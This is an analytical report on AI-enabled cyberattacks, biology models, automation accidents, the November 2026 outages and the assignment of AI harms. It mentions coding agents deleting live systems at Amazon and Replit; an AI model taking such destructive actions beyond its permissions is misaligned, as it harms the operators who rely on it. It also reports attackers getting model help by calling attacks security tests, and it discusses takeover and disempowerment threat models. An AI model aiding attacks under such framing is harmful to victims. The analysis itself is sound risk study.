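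ARTEX makes attacks faster and easier. Some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Small groups can run several campaigns at once, and people with little expertise can attempt attacks that would otherwise be beyond them. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions.

Another campaign began with a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) explains that attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but that these are not confirmed breaches. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the compromise gave attackers access to that many customers' systems.

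The attackers have mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI found that these were cheap and capable enough, and that they apparently helped when the user described the attack as a security test. This supports the claim that hacking skills spread cheaply, but weakens the claim that serious harm requires the newest models, since the attackers did not need Mythos or Astra.

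Attackers still seem to want the laboratories' models. ARTEX can connect to Claude and GPT models. Amazon set up decoy computers that recorded agents looking for passwords to commercial AI services. The attackers then used stolen access to run more searches. Amazon had moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved and could not check whether the agents had succeeded elsewhere.

ARTEX's creator said the platform was meant only for authorised testing and took down the original in October, but copies and a paid version remained, and its use continued. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, though nobody knows how many belonged to criminals.

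### Is the laboratory still the source?

If a criminal connects ARTEX to Claude, the attack clearly involves a frontier system, even though an individual outside the laboratories built the platform. An attack through a DeepSeek model is harder to classify, because people could reasonably disagree about whether DeepSeek's models are close enough to the most capable ones for it to count as a frontier laboratory.

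The World Internet Conference committee proposes dividing responsibility according to who controls the models, permissions and applications. By that standard, a laboratory is responsible for the safeguards on requests that pass through its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model is responsible for deciding to publish it, but cannot supervise other people's private copies. In both cases, the attacker is responsible for choosing the target.

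Capability matters as well as control, because the laboratories usually reach new capabilities first. When one of them shows that a model can take over a network, its competitors learn that this is possible and have a reason to build one that does the same. The laboratory has then contributed to later attacks even if nobody uses its model in them. But competitors also do their own research, so if one laboratory stopped, that might only delay the capability.

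The laboratories are the main source of new capabilities, but they are often not the source of a particular attack. Limits on what they train could delay the next dangerous capability but would not affect a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Do tests overstate the danger?

The virology results are a good reason to doubt that high test scores mean great danger in practice. The models did far better than experts on tests, but novices given eight weeks' access to mid-2025 models had little success in the laboratory. AISI's simulated network also had no defenders. A forecast based on either the virology scores or AISI's result would probably overestimate the number of successful attacks.

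But some testing conditions make the models look less capable. AISI limits each task in its 80 per cent measure to 2.5 million tokens and uses only simple software to connect the model to its tools. In the 32-step attack, results were still improving when models reached the 100-million-token limit. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed twice as many attacks as the earlier one, but each had only ten attempts, so much of the difference could be due to chance.

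Outside the tests, laboratories' agents have now broken into real organisations, and ARTEX has been effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals and old services. ARTEX generates a lot of activity that could alert security staff, but they have little time to respond. Test scores are therefore a better guide to attacks on neglected systems than to attacks on well-defended ones, and many organisations have both.

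### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. They can also inspect their own source code and test a program before releasing it. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. OpenAI is reporting the two flaws Astra found in its browser test to the software's maintainers, and plans to give more defenders access to the model's advanced abilities. If the makers of important software fixed most of its flaws this way, better models could eventually make attacks harder.

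Once someone finds a flaw, engineers still have to write an update, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Google warned in November that attackers were using AI to examine software updates, work out which flaw each one corrected and build an attack on it. An update can therefore put organisations that are slow to install it in more danger, but installing it in a hurry risks an outage.

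Defence against a biological attack would be slower. A software company can send an update to millions of computers in hours, but people have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up research on medicines and vaccines, and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

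### Biology models built elsewhere

In biology, the most dangerous skills may come from models much smaller than the large, general ones on which the capability argument rests. Evo 1 and Evo 2 were trained on genetic sequences instead of ordinary text. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, neither of which is a frontier laboratory, used them to design genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working viruses that killed *E. coli*. According to Hindustan Times, a fairly small model trained on detailed biological data could also design toxins.

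*Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) argues that the Evo models did not really create new viruses, but mostly reproduced one they had already learned. The blogger, who has some academic experience with bacteriophages, compares the work to training a model on many copies of one famous poem, giving it the opening lines and then praising it for writing poetry. Even so, eukaryote would like researchers to stop, in case later models do better.

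A design is also not yet a weapon, because somebody still has to make the virus, and a virus that infects bacteria does not threaten people directly. General models could add to the danger by helping people without specialist training use a biology model and carry out the laboratory work. The danger would then come from the two kinds of model together, and an AI company that restricted its own chatbot would control only part of it.

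## Could systems that are not advanced cause a catastrophe?

A simple automated system can be connected to something very dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight for nuclear missiles, and the officer on duty had to decide whether the warning was real. Simple systems that don't involve nuclear weapons could plausibly kill thousands of people, but it is hard to see how they could kill millions.

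### Why Perrow thought some accidents inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. In his book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that two properties together make a system prone to disaster. One is tight coupling, which leaves no slack between a fault and its consequences. The other is *interactive complexity*, where parts can affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand.

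When a system has both properties, small faults can combine unexpectedly, and the damage spreads while the staff are still working out what has happened. Careful staff help only so much, because they can't practise for a combination no one has thought of. Perrow concluded that serious accidents are bound to happen in such systems eventually, so he called these accidents "normal", though he expected them to be rare.

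An invented example shows how two safe devices can be dangerous together. An underground train has a smoke detector that stops the train when it senses smoke, and a lock that keeps the doors shut unless the train is at a platform, so that nobody falls onto the track. Engineers test each device separately, and both pass. Then a seat catches fire in a tunnel. The detector stops the train between stations, the lock keeps the doors shut, and the passengers are trapped with the smoke. Neither device has broken, so a spare detector or a spare lock would not have helped.

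The number of people hurt depends on the coupling, or how quickly one failure leads to the next. If the smoke takes 20 minutes to fill the carriage, the driver has time to walk back and unlock the doors by hand, but if it takes two minutes, the driver probably doesn't. The engineers could add a handle that lets passengers open the doors anywhere, but then a frightened passenger might use it during an ordinary stop in the tunnel and step out beside a live rail.

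NASA appears to have lost a spacecraft in much the same way, as Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) describe in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. When the Mars Polar Lander lowered its legs during descent, the movement produced a false signal. The software engineers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines too early. The craft crashed even though the legs and the software both worked correctly.

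Engineers often guard against failure with backups. If each of three engines has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing its oil on a flight, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together about once in a trillion flights. But a Lockheed airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left a small seal off each engine.

Safety devices can also cause accidents. Engineers added a piece of metal to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra precaution. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow thought people should not build systems of this kind where an accident would be extremely serious.

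Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, as summarized by Psych Safety, classes a failure as a *system accident* rather than an ordinary component failure if the designers had not anticipated how the faults would interact. By that test, the 2025 AWS outage was probably a system accident, since two copies of one program clashed unexpectedly. The CrowdStrike crash was closer to a component failure, because a single bad file caused it. Perrow's theory therefore explains only some of the harm that ordinary automation causes.

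### Can engineers design these accidents away?

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic control, for example, is safe largely because it divides the sky into sectors, limits how aircraft pass from one to the next, and keeps them far enough apart for someone to correct a mistake in time. Designers can also limit the harm from accidents they don't foresee, for instance by equipping ships with lifeboats.

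These remedies can be expensive or slow a system down. Keeping aircraft further apart means fewer can fly, and companies often choose tightly coupled designs because they are more efficient. Few share-trading firms would volunteer to slow down. The methods engineers use to look for danger may also be out of date. Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most of them are 50 to 70 years old and that their assumptions about what causes accidents are no longer complete.

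Some evidence suggests that management is more to blame than design. ARIA (2015), a French government review of accidents in automated plants, found that human and organisational factors mattered most when staff had to act on information from an automated system. Managers can improve training and how they divide tasks, so they may be able to prevent more accidents than Perrow thought possible.

But sensible local decisions can still combine to cause a disaster. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* describes the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep. The officer who should have checked had gone to the wheelhouse to keep the ship on schedule, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light, so he assumed they were shut.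 Water flooded the open car deck and the ship capsized, killing 193 people. A sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely.

Perrow's theory does not give an accident rate. A regulator can learn from it that a power grid is the kind of system that may one day fail badly, but not whether to expect that before 2030.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a secret command centre near Moscow. Computers there searched satellite data for missiles leaving American bases. Shortly after midnight they reported a launch, and then four more.

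Petrov correctly decided that the warning was a false alarm. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds as a launch, and that the program meant to filter out such errors had failed.

Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives Stanislav Petrov's reasons for judging the missile warning false. He thought the United States would begin a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, not with five missiles. He also doubted the satellite technology. Ground radar, which was more reliable, showed nothing unusual, although it would not have picked up real missiles until some minutes later.

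Petrov's check was useful because he drew on information from outside the satellite system. A second officer who only read the same screen would have seen the same five missiles. Petrov knew something about American strategy and the satellites' weaknesses, and he had a separate instrument. He also had a few minutes to think and was willing to judge the computer wrong.

The safeguard was still fragile. Petrov later spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", and another officer might have passed the warning on. If a warning system raised one false alarm a year and the officer on duty passed on one in ten, the country's leaders would receive a false warning about once a decade. Petrov's superiors praised him at first but then reprimanded him over his paperwork, which did little to encourage others to follow his example.

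Nobody knows how close this false alarm came to causing a war. If Petrov had passed on the warning, other people would still have had to decide to fire, and the radar might have contradicted the satellites in time. Even so, the incident is the best evidence that a system can be dangerous without being very capable. The computer's error was so dangerous because people might have responded to it by firing nuclear weapons.

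### Harm that builds up slowly

An Ohio University *Book Review* of Perrow's work on accidents points out that he left out harm that systems do while working as intended, such as pollution from burning fuel. Some writers on AI think a catastrophe could similarly result from many smaller harms rather than from a single dangerous system.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. *Decisive* risk comes from a sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control. *Accumulative* risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

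In her main example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made sensible public debate almost impossible, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust. Then an AI-driven cyber attack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

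Some parts of her example are already happening, including cyber attacks, surveillance and convincing fakes. Mass unemployment is not, and the attack that starts the collapse requires a very capable adversary, so the example doesn't show that simple systems could cause such a collapse by themselves.

One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but it is weak evidence for a permanent collapse, because economies recovered.

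In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a version in which competition between companies causes the harm. Software becomes able to do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies start trading mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and eventually need no human workers. They sell plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to show in court that they have harmed anyone. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on these companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up the farmland and drinking water that people need to survive.

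Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves to keep up. The ending stays the same because the competitive pressure remains no matter who takes each step, and changing one company's software would not remove it.

That pressure already exists, for example among trading firms. But most of the story assumes far more capable AI. It begins with an algorithm that nobody has invented yet and goes on to factories that can build almost anything without people. Competition alone also doesn't explain the ending. A company whose software served its owners would have no reason to use up their drinking water, so the software's goals must also differ from theirs.

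*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the reasons that economies and governments serve people. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because companies and governments need people's work. Pay for labour has been around 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century, and a state that depends on taxing its workers has a reason to keep them content.

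If AI did the work that people do now, governments and companies would have less reason to look after people. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse. People might grow richer for a while even as they lost influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, so making every system obey its designers would not be enough to prevent it.

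The early steps toward a permanent loss of human influence could happen in the near term, since companies are already under pressure to let AI make decisions that people used to make. The permanent loss itself would require AI that could replace people in nearly all mental work, which is far beyond a trading program or a factory controller, and the frontier laboratories would be the most likely to build it. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about how the whole economy uses AI, but it is not clear evidence that systems from outside the laboratories are the greater danger.

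Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group count only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or their trust in institutions may also organise and demand new laws. The American states suing OpenAI are a small example. Kulveit and colleagues do consider such resistance, but they expect economic and political pressures to wear it down. Jedlička still thinks that conflict over AI could be among the worst disruptions and could begin before the most advanced systems exist.

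### Would normal safeguards be enough?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts that if a single AI system ran an essential service such as the power grid, people might worry about one bug or virus causing havoc. But he thinks this is a fairly predictable problem that normal mechanisms will handle, especially because so many people distrust AI and doubt that it is robust. He described his thoughts on the subject as very speculative.

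In 2026 the Bank of England found that financial firms were cautious about AI, which supports his view. But distrust of AI helps less with ordinary software. Few Amazon customers would have thought to distrust the program that updated the company's address records, and many probably didn't know it existed.

One reader replied to Ngo with the example of the 2010 flash crash. Regulators introduced new rules afterwards, but these were not enough to protect investors in another crash on 24 August 2015. In that crash, the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares, diverged from the value of what the funds held.

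Regulators had studied the 2010 crash closely and had five years to prepare, so the reply is a good answer to anyone who expects a known problem to stay solved. It is less effective against Ngo's claim about catastrophe because, although normal mechanisms left the market fragile, the damage was limited and neither crash became a financial crisis.

In 1994, a China Airlines jet crashed while approaching Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The design of its flight-control software was one of the factors. Leveson explains that earlier incidents had exposed the problem and that a fix was available. But no one had officially named the software as a cause of those incidents, so the fix was recommended rather than required. The airline decided to delay it until the computers next needed repair.

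Safeguards of this kind improve mainly after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable when accidents are small enough to learn from, but much less reassuring when the first failure would be disastrous.

### How bad could it get?

The harm from an accident depends on what is nearby as well as on the fault, so an accident can have both of Perrow's properties and kill nobody. At Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, an oil rig drilled into a mine beneath the lake. According to the encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents*, the whole lake drained in seven hours and nobody died.

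A fault in an automated system could kill thousands of people if it released something poisonous near a city. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. Automation was not the main cause, but a control program could in principle cause a similar leak by opening the wrong valve or failing to show operators a dangerous rise in pressure.

A power cut would probably have to last much longer than the one in 2003 to kill that many people. In a population of 50 million, roughly 1,200 people die on an ordinary day. If a ten-day blackout raised the death rate by 10 per cent, about 1,200 more people would die, and a 30 per cent rise would mean about 3,600 more deaths. These percentages are invented, and the real effect would depend on the weather and on how long water supplies and hospital generators kept working.

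An economic catastrophe would also need a long failure. The 2003 blackout cost Canada about 0.06 per cent of a year's output. A recession that cut the year's output by 4 per cent would cost nearly 70 times as much. Damage on that scale is easier to imagine if power or payments failed for weeks, so that businesses could not pay their staff and began to close.

When many organizations depend on the same systems, a widespread failure is more likely, but it may still be short. Woods (2025), who studies how complex systems fail, pointed to outages at AWS, Microsoft's Azure and the internet company Cloudflare within about a month of each other. Engineers restored all three companies' services long before the damage approached a national crisis.

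Simple systems could therefore plausibly cause a smaller catastrophe, with thousands of deaths or a severe national slump. A disaster that killed millions would probably require an additional factor, such as the missiles of 1983, the attackers in Kasirzadeh's example or the far more capable AI that Critch and Kulveit's group assume.

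## What caused the outages of November 2026?

Ordinary faults appear to have caused the two largest outages of November 2026. A hidden bug took down Microsoft's email service for almost 24 hours. The next day, work on a router in Arkansas disrupted air traffic control so badly that the US government halted takeoffs nationwide. Other large organisations had trouble in the same week, and some officials blamed AI indirectly, arguing that it was finding software flaws so quickly that organisations were breaking their own systems in the rush to fix them. Nothing published supports that explanation for the two largest outages, and there is little evidence for it in the other cases.

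### Six days of failures

The news site Protos (2026) followed the outages as they happened, and the L.A. Times collected most of the explanations that the organisations gave:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November | Microsoft 365, including Outlook email and Teams | A hidden bug in gateway servers |
| 13 November | Air traffic control communications | A new router that flooded the network with data |
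| 13–14 November | Workday, which employers use for payroll | None known |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | An internal software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines' departures, for more than 90 minutes | None known |
| 17 November | Apple's iCloud and App Store | An unspecified internal update |
| 17 November | The internal classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance |

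Workday serves more than 11,500 organisations, and many of their workers could not clock in. United held its flights after pilots reported losing aircraft data. Among the smaller failures, network maintenance disrupted the National Weather Service's website for about an hour on the Tuesday.

Most of the explanations were no more than a sentence long. Only Microsoft and the air traffic control authorities have released enough detail for outsiders to understand what went wrong.

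### Microsoft's hidden bug

In July, Microsoft began installing a fix on the gateway servers that handle traffic for its email service, Exchange Online. The fix contained a bug that, under heavy load, made many tasks queue for the same shared resource and stalled work. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that the company's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, while the bug was worse on newer machines with more cores. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

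Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the bug on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced the gateway's capacity, traffic from Teams had moved onto the same gateway, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft considers all three normal, even in combination, and says they would have done no harm without the bug.

Once some servers failed, the others had to take over their work. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was out of service. If 100 servers shared the load equally and 14 failed, each of the other 86 would have to do about 16 per cent more work than usual. If the bug then disabled 20 of those, the remaining 66 would each have to do about 52 per cent more than usual, and the bug would be more likely to disable them too. Microsoft's automatic system was moving users away from failing servers, which is normally the right response,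 but here it spread the failure. More than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but they failed to because of a separate problem, which Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna mentioned but did not describe.

Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overloaded each server that came back, much as it had at AWS a year earlier. Microsoft also could not fix the problem by reversing its latest change, because the faulty code was months old. Engineers had to disconnect servers in batches, restart them, apply a new fix and restart them again.

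International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community health services. Some operations did not go ahead, and doctors had trouble making urgent referrals, including for cancer. The Anderson Economic Group estimated total losses at about $7 billion, in the same range as estimates for the 2003 blackout before adjusting for inflation. Any such figure depends heavily on how much of the lost work people caught up on later.

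Microsoft quickly announced that the cause was "not related to cyber or AI". Its final report also ruled out the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Microsoft was judging its own systems, but the detailed account of the bug makes sense without an attacker or an AI model.

### How a router in Arkansas stopped the country's flights

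The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, relies on a telecommunications network that the contractor L3Harris owns and maintains. The network carries radar data and radio signals between controllers and distant sites. L3Harris has been replacing the network's copper lines with fibre-optic cable. WSOC-TV reports that this work involves new routers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise's subsidiary Juniper that translate between the older and newer parts of the network.

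Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a House of Representatives subcommittee on 1 December how one of these installations had gone wrong. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* gives his account:

1. On 21 October, an L3Harris technician tried to install a new router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He failed, and the work stopped.
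2. He returned on 13 November and had difficulty again. He did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the router from configuring itself properly.
3. He forced the installation through.
4. The resulting configuration set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, and the flood spread across the network.

The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, enough to destabilise its old equipment. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) relays the agency's finding that the attempts disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of the 22 en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude between airports. Controllers reported intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines.

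At about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, the FAA ordered a *ground stop*, which keeps aircraft from taking off. About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, so controllers could keep talking to pilots and tracking their aircraft, and all of them landed safely. Departures resumed at 8.15 p.m. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, affecting over 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. The FAA says the ground stop did not directly cause every cancellation that Friday.

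The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, which were both sending too much traffic. The FAA then turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble had begun and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones.

Senators wanted to know why this work was being done on a busy Friday afternoon. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports that Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said his department had thought El Dorado was so remote that the work would have little or no effect on national airspace. But El Dorado's messages could reach equipment all over the country through the network.

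### Who was at fault?

L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says that a recent change from copper to fibre made it worse. It has asked the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, for a software change. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the manufacturer believes its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". According to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*, Duffy told senators on 2 December that the router was sound and that L3Harris had configured and placed it in a way that made messages circulate repeatedly. Bedford blamed a bad installation but also said that the episode had exposed a flaw in the network's design.

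Several of these explanations could be true at once. A faulty line could have left the new router with the wrong settings, and the older routers could then have reacted badly to its messages. But the remedy depends on the cause. Closer supervision might be enough if the technician's mistake was the whole problem, but if the two types of router don't work together, even a careful installer could cause another flood.

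AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that L3Harris had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without incident, and that Senator Maria Cantwell asked Duffy why this one was different. The earlier successes suggest that something was unusual about El Dorado, such as the fault in the fibre line. But another new router that went into service in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned, so the botched installation in Arkansas may not explain everything. The answer matters for future flights because the FAA plans to replace more than 3,600 routers.

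Everyone involved also has an interest in the outcome. L3Harris earns roughly $1 billion from the FAA for maintaining the network, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise sells the routers. Duffy is asking Congress for another $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, and he and the president have cited the failure as a reason to provide it.

The FAA had not independently confirmed L3Harris's findings when the company announced them, according to KSL, and Bedford's account rests on a preliminary analysis. Duffy says L3Harris has refused to hand over its network logs. The company replies that FAA officials began reviewing them at its headquarters the day after the failure. Bedford told reporters that the agency had not been able to interview the technician. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate both L3Harris's work and the FAA's supervision of it.

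Many people at first suspected AI. The FAA had a new AI tool, SMART, which looks for problems in the flight schedule and suggests new routes. Jalopnik's *FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the roll-out had started only the day before, and that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, did not rule out a connection when reporters asked him. Duffy later said that SMART had played no part. The tool runs from one site near Washington and only sends recommendations to the control centres, according to Arab News' *Flights halted at airports across US*. Duffy's department was not a neutral judge of its own tool, but it is hard to see how a system with that role could have flooded the network from Arkansas.

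### Did hurried patches break old systems?

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a subtler claim about AI. He argued that AI now finds software flaws across huge numbers of systems so quickly that companies and government agencies feel they must install updates to repair them, called *patches*, immediately and often all at once. Old systems can't cope with so many changes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, similarly attributed the outages to organisations patching and upgrading vulnerable old systems, though his explanation did not mention AI.

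The reasoning is plausible. Suppose that each patch has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a serious outage. An organisation that installs 1,000 patches a year then has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one. If it installs 5,000, the chance rises to about 39 per cent. If it also rushes its testing and so doubles the risk from each patch, the chance is about 63 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the Bank of England raised the same concern in July.

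Whether this happened in November is a separate question. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that Wall Street and NSA sources had told Congress that updates meant to protect against AI attacks had triggered the outages. An unnamed congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than the system could handle. The article's headline goes much further than this. Neither a bank nor the NSA has publicly admitted anything of the kind, and the sources were describing people's response to AI, not an AI system that malfunctioned or attacked.

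The claim fits the two best-documented outages poorly. Microsoft's bug did come from a fix, but the company had started installing the fix in July, and nobody has shown that it repaired a flaw found by AI. The ground stop began with new hardware, not a security patch. The hardware was part of a routine replacement of copper wire, and the technician had first tried to install it three weeks earlier.

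For JPMorgan and the NSA, there is at least some evidence, though it comes second-hand from unnamed people. JPMorgan's software bug could have arrived in a hurried patch or been there for years, like Knight Capital's. The NSA described its maintenance as scheduled and routine, which doesn't sound rushed. Its network is also cut off from the public internet, so it would be harder for outsiders to attack and perhaps less urgent to patch.

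Apple's outage followed an update, but the company has not said what the update was for. The Workday and United outages have no stated cause. Warner may well be right about the pressure on organisations, but his account is unproven for all seven outages and looks wrong for the two that did the most damage. The release notes and change records for JPMorgan's and Apple's updates would help settle whether his account is right, particularly if they recorded who found the flaw and how long the companies spent testing.

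### Was the week unusual?

Rob Karas, an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, thought the week was less remarkable than it seemed. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he compared the number of network outages with the previous 52 weeks and found it slightly, but not significantly, higher. He agreed that the ground stop and the Microsoft failure were big events.

T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the L.A. Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency, possibly AI. Herbert Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford University, thought a common cause very unlikely but did not rule it out. The FBI published its warning about ARTEX on the day of the ground stop, but none of the organisations' explanations involves that platform.

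How improbable the week was depends on how often such outages normally happen. If 500 organisations are prominent enough for an outage to make national news, and each has one every two years on average, the country would see nearly five in an average week, and seven or more in about one week out of five. If each has one only every ten years, a week with seven or more would come about once in three centuries. Both calculations assume that the outages are independent. Karas's team tried to measure the normal rate, but Marlin gave no figure for it. News coverage also makes clusters look bigger, because reporters are more likely to notice a weather website going down for an hour after a nationwide ground stop.

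Karas's comparison has weaknesses, however. It counted outages, apparently without weighting them by the number of people affected, so it can't show whether the amount of damage was normal. He spoke on a Wednesday about "last week", and if he meant the week that ended on Sunday 15 November, he left out JPMorgan, United, Apple and the NSA, which had problems on the following Monday and Tuesday. And if AI has been pushing organisations to patch faster throughout 2026, the 52 weeks he used for comparison would already include some of the resulting outages. The figures are good evidence against a sudden surge that week, but not against a gradual rise.

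### What each view can take from it

This week's outages better support people who worry most about other deployed systems. Microsoft's outage showed how many institutions depend on the same software, as one bug cut off email for hospitals, courts and government offices in dozens of countries and interrupted some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's services. The ground stop showed tight coupling, since one router disrupted most of the country's en route centres before anyone had traced the fault. As far as anyone has shown, both failures happened without an adversary or a learned model. Microsoft's outage alone cost an estimated $7 billion, far more than the known financial cost of the laboratories' break-ins.

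But both failures ended within about a day and were far from catastrophic. The ground stop was a safety measure that worked.

People who think the laboratories are the greater danger can reasonably cite Warner's argument to show how frontier models could cause outages without attacking anyone. That harm would be structural, since the model would have found a real flaw and the engineers would have been right to repair it. People who hold this view can't yet count any of the seven outages as an example. But the absence of a proven AI attack that week doesn't refute their view, because they expect severe attacks to be rare, so most weeks would pass without one even if they were right.

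The week's outages are a reason for both sides to worry about old infrastructure. Marcus Rogers, who directs a cyber forensics laboratory at Purdue, asked how much easier a deliberate attack would be if a tiny human error could cause this much trouble. An attack might not be easy, since the attacker would first have to get into a private network that the L3Harris technician was authorised to work on. But an attacker who got in, with or without a frontier model, would not need to invent a new way to overload the old equipment. The FAA has turned off the function that caused this flood, but much of the equipment it overwhelmed is still in use.

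## Who is the source of the danger when a laboratory's model runs inside another company's system?

Either the laboratory or the operator, the company that runs its model, can be the source of the danger. For a single accident, the answer depends on the rule used to assign harm. When coding agents deleted live systems at Amazon and at the software company Replit, tighter permissions would probably have prevented the damage, so the operators look more responsible. The laboratory matters more when one fault in its model could affect thousands of operators at once.

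### How far the two groups overlap

Many financial firms now rely on AI that somebody else built. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) summarises answers from 196 British firms. Of these, 86 per cent used AI, up from 75 per cent in 2024. Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems reported and 53 per cent of those the firms considered most important. Generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, made up 56 per cent of all the systems.

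These figures don't give the exact share of embedded models. An outside supplier might be a small company selling its own fraud detector, with no laboratory involved, and a bank might count an assistant as its own work even though it rents the model inside it. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the mix of firms and the questions changed between the surveys, and that the detailed results, which come mostly from the 105 firms that answered in full, don't describe the whole sector.

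Firms have given these systems little freedom so far. Among those that answered in full, 80 per cent had deployed agents, but most only made recommendations to people. Lewis Silkin reports that 2 per cent of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to carry out trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even in their future plans.

Christine Lagarde said in an October speech, reported by The Brussels Times, that nearly nine in ten significant banks in the euro area also use generative AI. The two groups therefore overlap in many companies, but mostly in tasks where a person still makes the decision.

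### Three rules for assigning harm

Suppose that a bank's assistant, built on a laboratory's model, sends a customer's savings to a stranger. There are at least three ways to decide whose harm this is:

- Under the *developer rule*, it belongs to the laboratory, because the laboratory trained the model that made the mistake.
- Under the *operator rule*, it belongs to the bank, because the bank let the model move money.
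- Under the *prevention rule*, it belongs to whichever party could have prevented it by making a different choice.

The developer rule is easy to apply if we know which model was running, but it puts the blame on the laboratory even when a bank has connected the model to the wrong accounts. The operator rule puts the blame on the bank even if the model failed to follow a clear instruction in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed.

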